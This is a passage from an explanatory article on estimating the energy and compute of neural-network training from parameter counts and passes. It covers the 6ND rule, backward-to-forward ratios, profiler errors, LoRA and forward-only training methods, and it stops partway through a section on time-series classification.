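# Estimating the energy cost of training neural networks from parameter counts and passes

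## Parameters, passes, operations and energy

People who want to know how much electricity it took to train a neural network often have no meter reading. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the network, called parameters, by the number of times data passed through the network during training. One fixed factor converts this product into arithmetic operations, and a second converts the operations into energy. Researchers use these estimates to compare designs and to work out how much energy published models took to train. The method works well for some comparisons and badly for others because of the assumptions behind the multiplication.

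### A network with eight parameters

Suppose that a network predicts the rent of a flat from its floor area, the age of the building and the distance to the city centre. The first layer computes two intermediate values, each a weighted sum of the three inputs, and the second layer computes the rent as a weighted sum of those two values. The first layer therefore has six weights and the second has two. These eight weights are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so N = 8. Most real networks also add a constant to each sum and apply a simple non-linear function to the result, but these additions hardly matter in large layers. For example, a layer that joins 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights and only 4,096 constants.

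A forward pass computes the output for one example, here one flat. Each of the eight weights multiplies one value, and the product is added to a running total. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-add, so the forward pass takes eight multiply-adds, or 16 operations.

The backward pass starts from the difference between the predicted rent and the true one and works back through the layers, computing a gradient for each weight. The gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. The usual rule is that this takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The rule is rough for a network this small, but it gives 32 operations for the backward pass and 48 for a full pass (forward and backward).

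Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 flats. One run through all of them is an epoch, so ten epochs make 10,000 full passes. Training usually groups the flats into batches of, say, 50, combines the gradients within each batch and adjusts the weights once per batch, which makes 200 adjustments over the ten epochs. Batch size changes the number of adjustments but not the number of passes, so it does not affect the estimate. It does, however, affect the energy actually used. Del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment*, metered the training of image classifiers and found that larger batches cut the energy considerably, mainly because training finished sooner.

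Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Some image models cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. For such models, it is natural to count one pass per token, so D is the number of tokens processed in training. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the original Transformer as an example, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. Training that model took 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens each, so D is 7.5 billion.

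### Size, work, speed and energy

The number of parameters measures a network's size. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a unit of work equal to one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Joules and kilowatt-hours measure energy, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Power is the rate of energy use, so a chip that draws 400 watts uses 400 joules every second, however many operations it completes in that time.

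The notation is easy to misread. Many papers, including *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021), use FLOPs for work and FLOPS for speed, so the two terms differ only in the case of the last letter. A "petaflops-day" is the amount of work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, roughly 10^20 FLOP, though the name sounds like a speed. GPU-days measure only time, though they can be mistaken for a measure of work (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most training). Epoch AI compares them to days of travel, which don't give a distance unless one knows whether the traveller walked or drove.

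Counting multiply-adds inconsistently causes a factor-of-two error. Chips usually carry out a multiply-add as a single instruction, so some software counts it as one operation, but the peak speeds on GPU data sheets usually count it as two. Dividing a number of multiply-adds by a speed in FLOP/s therefore gives half the correct running time, and so half the correct energy. This error also appears in published research. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) tried to replicate an earlier method for predicting running time from FLOP counts. The formula in the original article included the factor of two, but the code published with it did not.

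### The estimate and its four premises

Written out, the estimate is a chain of four terms:

training energy ≈ parameters × full passes × FLOP per parameter per full pass × joules per FLOP

The third term is usually six, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For the rent network, the first three terms multiply to 8 × 10,000 × 6 = 480,000 FLOP. For a language model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, they multiply to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

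The last term, the energy per operation, depends on the chip. *The Energy Cost of Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle in Communication Networks* (2024) uses a GPU that performs 312 trillion FLOP/s and draws 400 watts, which works out to about 1.3 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. At that rate, training the rent network takes less than a millionth of a joule, and training the language model takes about 43 kWh. A real run would use more energy, because no chip runs at its peak speed throughout training.

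The chain holds only if four premises do:

1. Each parameter does one multiply-add per forward pass. The rent network satisfies this exactly. A network that applies the same parameter at many places in an image does not, and neither does one that leaves some parameters idle. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and FLOP among transformers, but only 0.772 among convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

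2. A backward pass costs two forward passes. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a widely accepted heuristic for standard layers. The support that authors give for it varies in kind: *Resource-aware Deep Learning for Wireless Fingerprinting Localization* (2022) takes the factor from a timing of one small image network, which is evidence about seconds and only indirectly about operations.

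3. The count includes all passes. The final training run is seldom the only one. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, make the cost of a research result proportional to the product of three things: the cost of processing one example, the size of the dataset and the number of trial runs that developers make to choose settings. They cite one search that trained more than 12,800 networks. An estimate for the winning network alone would leave out nearly all of that work.

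4. Every operation costs the same energy. Practitioners might well assume so, according to *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), and infer that the energy per batch rises in a straight line with the number of trainable parameters. That paper's own model adds the cost of moving data between levels of memory, and fixed overheads for each pass and each layer. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) objects more bluntly that time and energy can be uncorrelated with FLOP, since fetching a number from main memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Its example is an automated design search that found faster models which needed 2.4 times as many FLOP.

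These premises can fail separately. For example, a FLOP count taken directly from the architecture does not depend on the first premise, but converting that count to joules still depends on the fourth.

### Why people use it

The estimate is appealing largely because it is convenient. Barba Roque and Cruz point out that measuring energy requires special software and direct access to the machine. But anyone can count operations from a description of the network without running it. A designer can therefore make the estimate before training, while the design can still be changed, and an outsider can make it years later from a published paper.

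*Midpoint Generative Models* (2026), a paper on image generation, shows the second use. It compares the computation needed to train its method with that of 21 earlier ones, most of whose papers omitted the number of chips or the running time. The paper counts a forward pass as 1 and a backward pass as 2, multiplies by the number of examples processed, and scales the result by the network's parameter count relative to a common network of 56 million parameters. Training that common network in the standard way on 200 million images, counting repeats, takes 600 million forward-pass equivalents. The paper's own method takes 350 million, with 150 million for a warm-up and 200 million for a main stage in which two networks train against each other. According to the paper, the measure is approximate, and scaling by parameter count misses differences in architecture, memory access and numerical precision.

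Fairness is another reason to count operations instead of metering electricity. Schwartz and colleagues coined the term "Green AI" for research that treats efficiency as a goal. They rejected metered electricity as a measure of efficiency because it depends on the hardware, so a laboratory with newer chips would look more efficient without having designed a better model. They recommended FLOP counts, which are the same on any machine and which they regarded as tied to energy use. They were less enthusiastic about parameter counts, since models of similar size often perform different amounts of computation.

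This argument works well for comparing designs, but it does not apply to estimating how much electricity a run consumed, because that depends on the hardware. The first three terms of the chain do not depend on hardware, so the estimate loses the advantage of hardware independence only when FLOP are converted to joules.

### Rank, ratio and kilowatt-hours

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for one people cannot measure, and what they need from it depends on how they use it. To choose which of two designs uses less energy, they need only the correct ranking. To decide whether a gain in accuracy justifies the extra energy, they need the ratio, since a gain worth twice the energy may not be worth twenty times as much. To plan a power supply, or to report the kind of energy figure that European law requires from some model providers, they need an absolute value in kilowatt-hours.

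In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) metered the energy used to train seven image classifiers on the same 10,000 images for 40 epochs on the same two GPUs. Ranking the models by FLOP per forward pass gave the same order as ranking them by energy, but energy was not proportional to FLOP. The largest model, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, required almost 300 times as many FLOP as the smallest, which was designed for phones, but used only 22 times as much energy. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, used 3.1 times as much energy as ViT-B/32, a transformer that uses larger patches than ViT-B/16, although their FLOP differed by only about 2%.

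In this experiment, parameter counts do not even rank the models correctly by energy use. All seven models processed the same images the same number of times, so multiplying parameters by passes per image ranks them by parameters alone. ViT-B/32 has three times the parameters of ConvNeXt-Tiny but used a third of the energy. The perfect ranking by FLOP is limited evidence because the experiment used one run per model and one type of GPU, but errors this large in the ratios are hard to attribute to chance.

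Del Rey and colleagues report a similar split for five other image classifiers. They found a strong rank correlation between FLOP and energy, between 0.70 and 0.89, but no linear relationship, so a model with twice the FLOP would not necessarily use twice the energy. The two hardware-free measures, parameter count and FLOP, can also disagree. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary transformers with a variant that reuses one set of parameters in every layer, and which design looked more efficient depended on whether they counted parameters or FLOP.

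Ratios are more reliable when the models differ only in size. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes adding layers to a simple network until it grew from 7,850 parameters to more than a billion. FLOP, energy and running time all rose linearly with the number of layers, though the experiment measured only forward passes. The paper still concludes that parameter count should not serve as a proxy for energy.

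Accurate ratios do not guarantee accurate kilowatt-hours, because the energy used per operation depends on the hardware. The GPU in *The Energy Cost of Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle in Communication Networks* is about 28 times as energy-efficient as the ordinary processor the paper compares it with. On that processor, the billion-parameter language model would need some 1,200 kWh instead of 43 for the same number of FLOP. The differences are smaller between machines that people actually choose among. When del Rey and colleagues trained the network MobileNet V2, a cloud machine used 0.14 joules per image, a low-end desktop GPU used 32% less, and a better one used 44% less.

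Decent estimates of each model's energy use don't guarantee a correct ranking. A method that comes within a factor of two of every model's true consumption is good enough for planning a power supply, but it can still put two models in the wrong order when one uses 30% more energy than the other.

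## Why training is counted as six operations per parameter per token

Two of the six operations are for the forward pass, and they follow from the definition of a multiply-add. The other four are for the backward pass and depend on the second premise. A short calculation shows why that premise holds for a single layer of weights.

### One layer, three matrix products

Suppose a layer with m inputs and n outputs processes a batch of B examples (for a language model, B tokens). The inputs form a B × m matrix X, and the weights form an m × n matrix W. The outputs form the B × n matrix Y = XW. Each of the Bn entries of Y is a sum of m products, which takes m multiply-adds, or 2m FLOP, so the forward pass takes 2Bmn FLOP.

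The backward pass starts from a matrix G of the same shape as Y. Each entry of G is the gradient for one output: how much the error would change if that output changed slightly. Training computes two more matrices from G:

- The gradient for the weights is XᵀG, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. It has mn entries, each a sum of B products, so it takes 2Bmn FLOP.
- The gradient for the inputs is GWᵀ. It has Bm entries, each a sum of n products, so it also takes 2Bmn FLOP.

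This layer's update uses only the gradient for the weights. The gradient for the inputs is needed to train the earlier layers. This layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer before it, so their gradient becomes the G of that earlier layer.

The same count applies to a single weight w that connects an input x to an output y. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies x by w and adds the product to y. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient for y by x and adds the product to the gradient for w. It also multiplies the gradient for y by w and adds the product to the gradient for x. That makes three multiply-adds, or six FLOP, per weight per example.

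The layer has N = mn weights, so each example takes 2N FLOP in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass, or 6N in all. The same holds for a stack of such layers if N is the total number of weights. Training on D tokens therefore takes C = 6ND FLOP. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the formula this way, and so does *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on a model for Earth observation.

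For example, a layer that joins 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 4,194,304 weights. With a batch of 512 tokens, the forward pass takes 2 × 512 × 4,194,304 FLOP, or about 4.29 billion. The gradient for the weights consists of 4.2 million sums of 512 products each, and the gradient for the inputs consists of 524,288 sums of 4,096 products each. Each gradient also takes about 4.29 billion FLOP. The total is 12.9 billion FLOP, or 25.2 million per token, which is six times the number of weights.

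The non-linear function after the layer adds little to the backward pass either. *Transformed Diffusion-Wave fPINNs* (2025), a paper on networks that solve physical equations, counts three operations per output for tanh, a common choice, while the two gradients in the example layer take 4,096.

Convolutional layers also satisfy the two-to-one rule, although they use each weight many times per image. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small computers that run neural networks on site, derives that training these layers takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass, but leaves open whether the same factor holds for recurrent networks and transformers. The calculation above shows that it holds for the matrix products that make up most of a transformer.

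### From image networks to language models

The rule is older than large language models. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) compared designs for image classifiers that took about the same time to run. They wrote that training takes roughly three times as long per image as testing, "one for forward propagation and two for backward propagation". Their claim was about time, and they gave no derivation or measurement to support it.

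OpenAI made the factor a standard tool in *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis of how much computation well-known AI systems had taken to train. Its formula multiplies five numbers: the multiply-adds in one forward pass, 2 FLOP per multiply-add, 3 for the forward and backward passes together, the number of training examples and the number of epochs. For a large image classifier from the ResNet family, this gives

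11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 128 epochs ≈ 10^19 FLOP,

or about 0.12 petaflops-days. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two to three.

As a check, OpenAI also estimated some systems' training compute from how long their chips ran. It multiplied chip time by peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that training achieves, which it usually assumed to be 33%. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflops-days and chip time gave 0.0058. Across the five systems for which OpenAI published both estimates, the two differ by a factor of at most about 1.4.

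The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the utilisation was a guess. For the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2, OpenAI assumed 50%, and its two estimates were 0.30 and 0.25. At the usual 33%, the second would have been about 0.17, a little over half of the first. The comparison can rule out large errors, but it can't distinguish a factor of 3 from 2.5.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, restated the rule in terms of the number of parameters, N. They put the forward pass at 2N FLOP per token plus a term for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. They then dropped that term because it was small in their models, which had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They took the backward pass to require about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which gave a total of 6N FLOP per token. For a whole run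 they wrote 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens per batch and S is the number of times training adjusts the weights. B times S is the number of tokens processed, D, so this equals 6ND.

Both formulas contain a six, but only Kaplan and colleagues' version depends on the first premise, because it starts from the parameters rather than the architecture's multiply-adds.

The estimate also depends on which parameters N includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which makes sense because looking up a row takes no multiplications. But they also left out the parameters of the model's last step, a matrix product that computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows the effect on 16 models. For the smallest, Kaplan and colleagues' definition gives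 0.33 million parameters instead of 5.2 million, so 6ND is 94% too low. For the largest, with 902 million parameters, it is 8% too low.

The other well-known study, the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Two papers can therefore both use 6ND for the same small model and report very different values.

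Researchers still use the rule in both forms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the factor of three to estimate the training computation of image classifiers whose papers did not report it. *BARTER* (2026), a paper on training networks with fewer weights, uses six FLOP per forward multiply-add for training from scratch, but counts the forward and backward operations separately for fine-tuning. The multiplier changes with the training method. Weights that stay fixed, for instance, need no gradient of their own, so *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) counts four FLOP per token for each of them instead of six.

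### When the ratio is not two

The calculation for one layer assumed that an earlier layer needs the gradient for the inputs, and it left out the weight update. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Sevilla (2021) examined both points and concluded that the ratio of backward to forward operations can range from 1:1 to 3:1.

The low end comes from the first layer. Its inputs are the data, which training does not change, so their gradient isn't needed. The backward pass through this layer is therefore a single matrix product, the same size as the forward pass.

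This makes a large difference in the rent network. The forward pass takes eight multiply-adds. The backward pass takes eight for the gradients of the weights but only two for the gradients of the inputs, since only the second layer needs them. The backward pass therefore takes 1.25 times as many operations as the forward pass, and the total is 20 FLOP instead of the 32 expected under the usual rule. *An Efficient Training Algorithm for Models with Block-wise Sparsity* (2025) gives an exact formula for two-layer networks that includes the smaller terms. For a batch of 50 flats, the formula gives 1,042 FLOP, or about 21 per flat.

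The exception matters less as networks get deeper. If a network has L layers that all take the same number of operations, the ratio is 2 − 1/L, which is 1.5 for two layers and 1.9 for ten. The exception disappears in a language model because the numbers that enter the first matrix are embedding parameters, so training needs their gradients too.

The high end comes from the weight update. In the simplest training method, the computer multiplies each gradient by a small constant and adds the result to the weight, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Hobbhahn and Sevilla count this as part of the backward pass. The update happens once per batch, so for a fully connected layer after the first, the ratio of backward to forward FLOP is 2 + 1/B, where B is the number of examples in the batch. The ratio is 3:1 for a batch of one example and 2.02:1 for a batch of 50.

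Adam, a more elaborate update method common for language models, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter by their count. The ratio then becomes 2 + 9/B, which is 11:1 for a single example and 2.0004:1 for the original Transformer's batches of 25,000 tokens. In convolutional layers, the update is negligible even for one image, because each weight is used in many multiply-adds per image but is updated only once.

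The ratio of backward to forward compute is typically 2:1 because most networks are deep and trained with large batches. The error is moderate even at the extremes. Multiplying the forward pass by three overstates the total by half when the true ratio is 1:1 and understates it by a quarter when the ratio is 3:1.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla tested the analysis with pyprof, an NVIDIA profiler (a program that records what a chip does while it runs). They built small networks to bring out each effect:

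| Network | Design | Backward-to-forward ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LinearNet | 150,528 inputs, then layers of 4,096, 128 and 10 | Fell towards 1:1 as batches grew |
| OneNet | One input, then the same three layers | Fell from about 3:1 towards 2:1 as batches grew |
| ConvNet | Two convolutional layers and one small linear layer | Did not change with batch size |
| DeeperConvNet | A similar network with extra convolutional layers in the middle | Rose from well below 2:1 towards 2:1 as they added layers |

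LinearNet and OneNet differ only in the number of inputs, which puts more than 99.9% of LinearNet's weights in the first layer, compared with less than 1% of OneNet's. The results match the theory, but the test was not fully independent of it, because the profiler counted some operations twice and missed others, and the authors corrected the counts by hand where they could. They also tested several standard ResNets, which deviated somewhat from 2:1, and attributed this to operations the profiler had missed.

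Timing a backward pass is a poor way to check the factor of two, because the ratios above are ratios of operations, and ratios of time differ. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024), a paper on dividing training among many GPUs, reports how long the three parts of a full pass took for language models with 1.5 to 28.3 billion parameters. The gradient for the inputs took about as long as the forward pass, but the gradient for the weights took only half to three quarters as long, so the backward pass took about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the forward pass. A likely reason is that the forward pass and the gradient for the inputs also include steps without weights, such as parts of attention, which take time but add little or nothing to the gradient for the weights.

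### Measured counts can be wrong

Shortly before the analysis with Sevilla, Hobbhahn tried to measure the operations instead of deriving them. *How to measure FLOP for Neural Networks empirically?* reports his tests of 13 image classifiers on one type of GPU, the Tesla P100. The forward pass was easy to count, and several free tools gave nearly the same answers, but they could not count the backward pass. The one method that covered both passes, an NVIDIA profiler combined with the program Nsight Systems, gave inconsistent results.

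Hobbhahn noticed the problem by changing the batch size. A batch of 64 images should take exactly 64 times as many operations as a single image, but for some networks the profiler's count did not grow in proportion. An operation-by-operation check showed that the profiler recorded zero FLOP for some operations and counted others more than once. In the forward pass of VGG13, it counted one operation 16 times.

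Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but could not restore the missing operations. In the cleaned data, convolutional and linear layers had a ratio of 2:1, and simple steps such as non-linear functions had a ratio of 1:1. Most networks had an overall ratio close to 2:1.

The exceptions were MobileNet and EfficientNet, which were designed to need few operations. They also had a utilisation of around 4%, while most of the others were between 30% and 75%. Hobbhahn attributes this to the profiler miscounting a type of layer that both networks use. That may explain the odd ratios, but it explains the low utilisation less well, because utilisation was also low when Hobbhahn took the forward count from another tool and tripled it. The two networks may really have run far below the chip's peak speed.

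After this experience, Epoch AI advised caution with profilers and recommended the formula instead. Formulas also need checking, because even parts of Epoch AI's guide use different multipliers. The main text multiplies the forward pass by 3, but the appendix on recurrent networks multiplies it by 3.5, which gives a result 17% higher. The appendix on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, likewise uses a backward-to-forward ratio of 2.5 instead of 2.

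Newer tools have not removed the problem. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training networks, now includes a FLOP counter, but *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) had to add its own formulas for operations the counter missed or modelled poorly. Some of those formulas are conventions, such as counting a square root as one FLOP and GELU, a common non-linear function, as six.

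Errors also occur in large commercial training runs. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of utilisation for 608 training jobs at NVIDIA. For the first, the training software calculates FLOP from the architecture and divides by time. For the second, counters on the chips record how much of the time the matrix units are active. One job on 288 GPUs had a utilisation of 54% by the first measure, which made it look like one of the best in the company, but only 26% by the second.

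The model compressed its internal vectors from 2,048 numbers to 512 before the main computation, but the software's formula used the full 2,048, which overstated the FLOP about threefold. With the correct formula, the first measure fell to 18%. In another group of jobs, the model had several kinds of layer, but the software counted them all as the same kind. These two errors affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation between the two measures rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

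GPUs carry out more than the 2Bmn FLOP of the derivation because they process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured this excess on two recent types of GPU. It averaged 2–3% for square matrices with at least 4,096 rows whose size suited the blocks, but could exceed 50% for matrices with fewer than 512 rows. Multiplying by those zeros also uses chip time and electricity, so 6ND can substantially underestimate the work the chip does for small layers.

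## When a multiplier is conservative

Whether a multiplier is conservative depends on the claim the estimate supports. An estimate is conservative if its likely error makes the claim harder to support. The backward pass can take between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass. A multiplier from the high end of that range is conservative for the claim that a run used less than 100 kWh, because the true figure is then probably below the estimate. If the claim is that the run used more than 100 kWh, the conservative choice is a low multiplier.

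To support the claim that training model A uses less energy than training model B, one must overestimate A's energy use and underestimate B's. Raising the multiplier for both does not help, because it cancels out of the ratio when both models receive full passes.

### A student and its teacher

The multiplier matters when the two models receive different kinds of pass. Suppose model A has 1 billion parameters and gets full passes over 10 billion tokens, while model B has 10 billion parameters and gets only forward passes over 2 billion tokens. This could happen if A learns to imitate B, with B processing the 2 billion tokens once and A then training on B's outputs for five epochs.

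The table gives parameters times passes, in units of 10^18, for three ways of counting the backward pass:

| One backward pass counts as | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Two forward passes | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Three forward passes | 40 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose A runs 10 full passes, each made up of a forward and a backward pass, and B runs 20 forward passes. Counting every forward or backward pass as one unit gives a tie at 20 units. The usual rule counts a backward pass as two units, so A uses 1.5 times as much energy as B. The low count is conservative for the claim that A uses more energy, and the high count is conservative for the claim that it uses less. The claim that A uses less fails under the low, usual and high counts. Counting a full pass as one unit gives 10 for A and 20 for B, which wrongly makes A appear to use half as much energy.

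If B also received full passes over its 2 billion tokens, A would cost half as much as B in every row.

### Training methods that change the factor

The usual six FLOP per parameter per token come from three equal matrix products. Some training methods add a product or leave one out:

| Treatment of the weights | Matrix products | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Forward, weight gradient, input gradient | 6 |
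| Training with all activations recomputed | The same three, with the forward product done twice | 8 |
| Frozen, but gradients pass through | Forward, input gradient | 4 |
| Frozen, forward passes only | Forward | 2 |
| Forward-only learning rule, one pass per example | Forward, weight gradient | 4 |

Training normally stores the inputs that each layer received in the forward pass (its activations) because the backward pass needs them. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing the inputs of only some layers and recomputing the others. Storing every other layer's inputs halves the memory they take up but adds one matrix product for every other layer, which raises the average multiplier from 6 to about 7. Recomputing everything raises it to about 8, so using 6 for such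 a run undercounts its computation by a quarter. That is conservative only if the claim is that the run used a lot of energy.

Adapters reduce the number of trainable parameters far more than they reduce the computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, keeps the original weights fixed. For each weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. If the weight matrix is d × d, the thin matrices have 2dr entries in total, where the rank r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million, a reduction of 99.6%.

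The frozen weights still take part in both passes. Raschka explains in *full finetuning vs lora cost* that gradients have to pass back through the rest of the network to reach the adapters in the earlier layers. Each frozen weight therefore takes four FLOP per token, and each adapter weight takes the usual six. The total is 4d² + 12dr FLOP per token, which in the example is 67.5 million, compared with 100.7 million for full fine-tuning.

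This is 2/3 + 2r/d of the compute for full fine-tuning, or 67% here. The formula agrees with jianyuh's (2025) blog summary of research at Thinking Machines Lab, which puts LoRA's share at slightly more than two thirds, and with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which gives about 67%. Multiplying only the trainable parameters by six would give 0.39 million FLOP per token, which is too low by a factor of about 170.

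The one-third saving applies to each pass. jianyuh also notes that LoRA tolerates large batches less well than full fine-tuning, so the same number of passes may not produce an equally good model.

A frozen teacher takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, but it can account for most of the total compute because teachers are often large. If a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 10 billion process the same token, the student takes 6 billion FLOP and the teacher 20 billion. An estimate based on the student alone would leave out more than three quarters of the work.

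### Forward-pass equivalents

*Midpoint Generative Models*, the image-generation paper that measures compute in forward passes of a 56-million-parameter network, uses this proxy carefully by also counting the passes of frozen networks. These passes account for much of the compute in some of the 21 earlier methods. CTM runs its teacher about 23 times for each training example, which accounts for about three quarters of its compute after initialisation. DFNO first generates a million examples with a teacher at 512 forward passes each, which accounts for about 60% of its compute after initialisation.

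The paper claims that its own method needs little compute, so a conservative comparison should undercount the compute used by other methods, and it mostly does. Where the compute for a component is hard to estimate, such as an extra network that judges image quality, the paper leaves it out and marks the total as a lower bound. For one method, two sources give different training schedules, so the paper reports a range of 480 to 2,048 million forward-pass equivalents. For four others, it gives no figure for the main training stage.

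The paper also slightly overcounts its own method. When gradients pass through a frozen network to its input, it counts three units, but two would be enough because the weight gradient is unnecessary. Its main stage uses 10 units per example by the paper's rule and 9 by the exact count, or 200 million in total instead of 180 million. The closest competitors, ECT at 204.8 million and VCT at 209.2 million, have no such step, so the error understates the method's advantage over them.

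Even so, a 2% lead over ECT in the main stage means little in such an approximate unit. With initialisation included, the paper's method totals 350 million, 56% less than ECT's 804.8 million. Nearly all of that difference comes from initialisation, which takes 150 million for the paper's method and 600 million for ECT, so the result depends mainly on which runs are counted.

The paper warns that forward-pass equivalents do not directly measure FLOP, GPU-hours or running time, and that its comparison does not rank the methods at equal training budgets or show that its own method runs faster. The totals leave out the search for good settings, repeated runs and the evaluation of the finished models.

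### Forward-only learning rules

Forward-only rules give each layer its own training signal, such as how well its outputs distinguish the classes, instead of passing a gradient from layer to layer. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) counts two convolutions' worth of multiplications per layer for one such rule, compared with three for backpropagation, the standard method.

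A forward-only rule can need more operations than backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton's original forward-forward algorithm runs each image through the network twice, once with the correct label and once with a wrong one, and learns from both. By the same count, this takes four matrix products, or eight FLOP per parameter.

Jaiswal and colleagues propose a version in which the neurons output only zeros and ones, so that most multiplications become look-ups. They estimate that it would use about a tenth of the energy or less, a figure they calculated for a proposed chip rather than measured. Their accuracy comparison is conservative, because they used tuned settings for the existing forward-only method and left their own mostly at default values. Their energy comparison is less conservative, because it covers only single passes. Their version trained for about twice as many epochs as the existing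 method, so over a whole run it would use about a fifth of the energy or less.

#### Mono-Forward

Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, tested forward-only training rules in almost 1,000 runs on four datasets of small images, measuring the power draw of an NVIDIA A100 GPU five times a second. The most successful rule was Mono-Forward, which trains one layer at a time. A small extra matrix predicts the image's class from the layer's outputs, and training adjusts the layer to improve that prediction. The layers before it are frozen and run forward only.

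The study compared Mono-Forward with backpropagation in two ways. In one, both methods made about the same number of passes over the data. In the other, each method trained until it stopped improving. The table shows Mono-Forward's results relative to backpropagation, with accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset and hidden layers | Energy, equal passes | Accuracy, equal passes | Energy, own convergence | Accuracy, own convergence |
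|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,000 | −2.2% | −0.22 | 3.64 times | +0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 × 1,000 | −4.3% | −0.49 | 4.03 times | +0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 2,000 | −19.9% | −1.11 | 3.20 times | +3.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 × 2,000 | −12.5% | +0.02 | 3.77 times | +5.04 |

The comparison at equal passes is conservative about the energy per pass, because Mono-Forward splits its passes among several stages and the authors rounded up the number of epochs per stage. On CIFAR-100, for example, Mono-Forward received 44 epochs, while backpropagation had used 42.9 on average.

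With the same number of passes, Mono-Forward's energy saving over backpropagation is much smaller than its reduction in operations. For the CIFAR-10 network, counting matrix products gives about 73 million FLOP per image for backpropagation and 22 million for Mono-Forward, averaged over its stages. Mono-Forward therefore needs about 70% fewer operations but uses only 20% less energy. The two methods took about the same time, so the saving came from lower power, 63 watts instead of 77.

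Both methods left the chip idle for most of the run, waiting for the next small task, which is also why removing operations did not make training faster. On the two smaller networks, storing the outputs of the frozen layers instead of recomputing them gave identical results, but training took about 3% longer. The authors expect the difference in power to narrow on a smaller chip or one that is kept busier.

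When each method trained until it stopped improving, Mono-Forward needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes as backpropagation and used 3.2 to 4.0 times as much energy in total. It was also clearly more accurate on the two CIFAR datasets, so this comparison does not give the energy needed for equal accuracy either. The study comes closest to that on CIFAR-100 at equal passes, where Mono-Forward matched backpropagation's accuracy with 12.5% less energy.

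Even that result depends on the stopping rule. Training with backpropagation stopped after 20 epochs without an improvement on held-out data, so nearly half of its 43 epochs came after the last improvement. Backpropagation might have reached similar accuracy with much less energy, and so might Mono-Forward. Spyra and Dzwinel conclude that no claim about a training algorithm's efficiency makes sense without its stopping rule.

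The other forward-only rules did worse. Forward-forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation, far more than the one-third increase per pass estimated from its operation count. Cascaded Forward, which attaches a separate classifier to each block, used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much and was 17 to 19 percentage points less accurate on the CIFAR datasets.

#### Time-series classification

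Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification*, fixed the number of epochs at 600 for every run. They trained networks to classify sequences such as heart recordings and sensor readings, using 112 datasets and an A100 GPU. They tested three alternatives to backpropagation:

- Direct random target projection gives each layer a fixed random transformation of the correct label in place of the gradient from the layer above.
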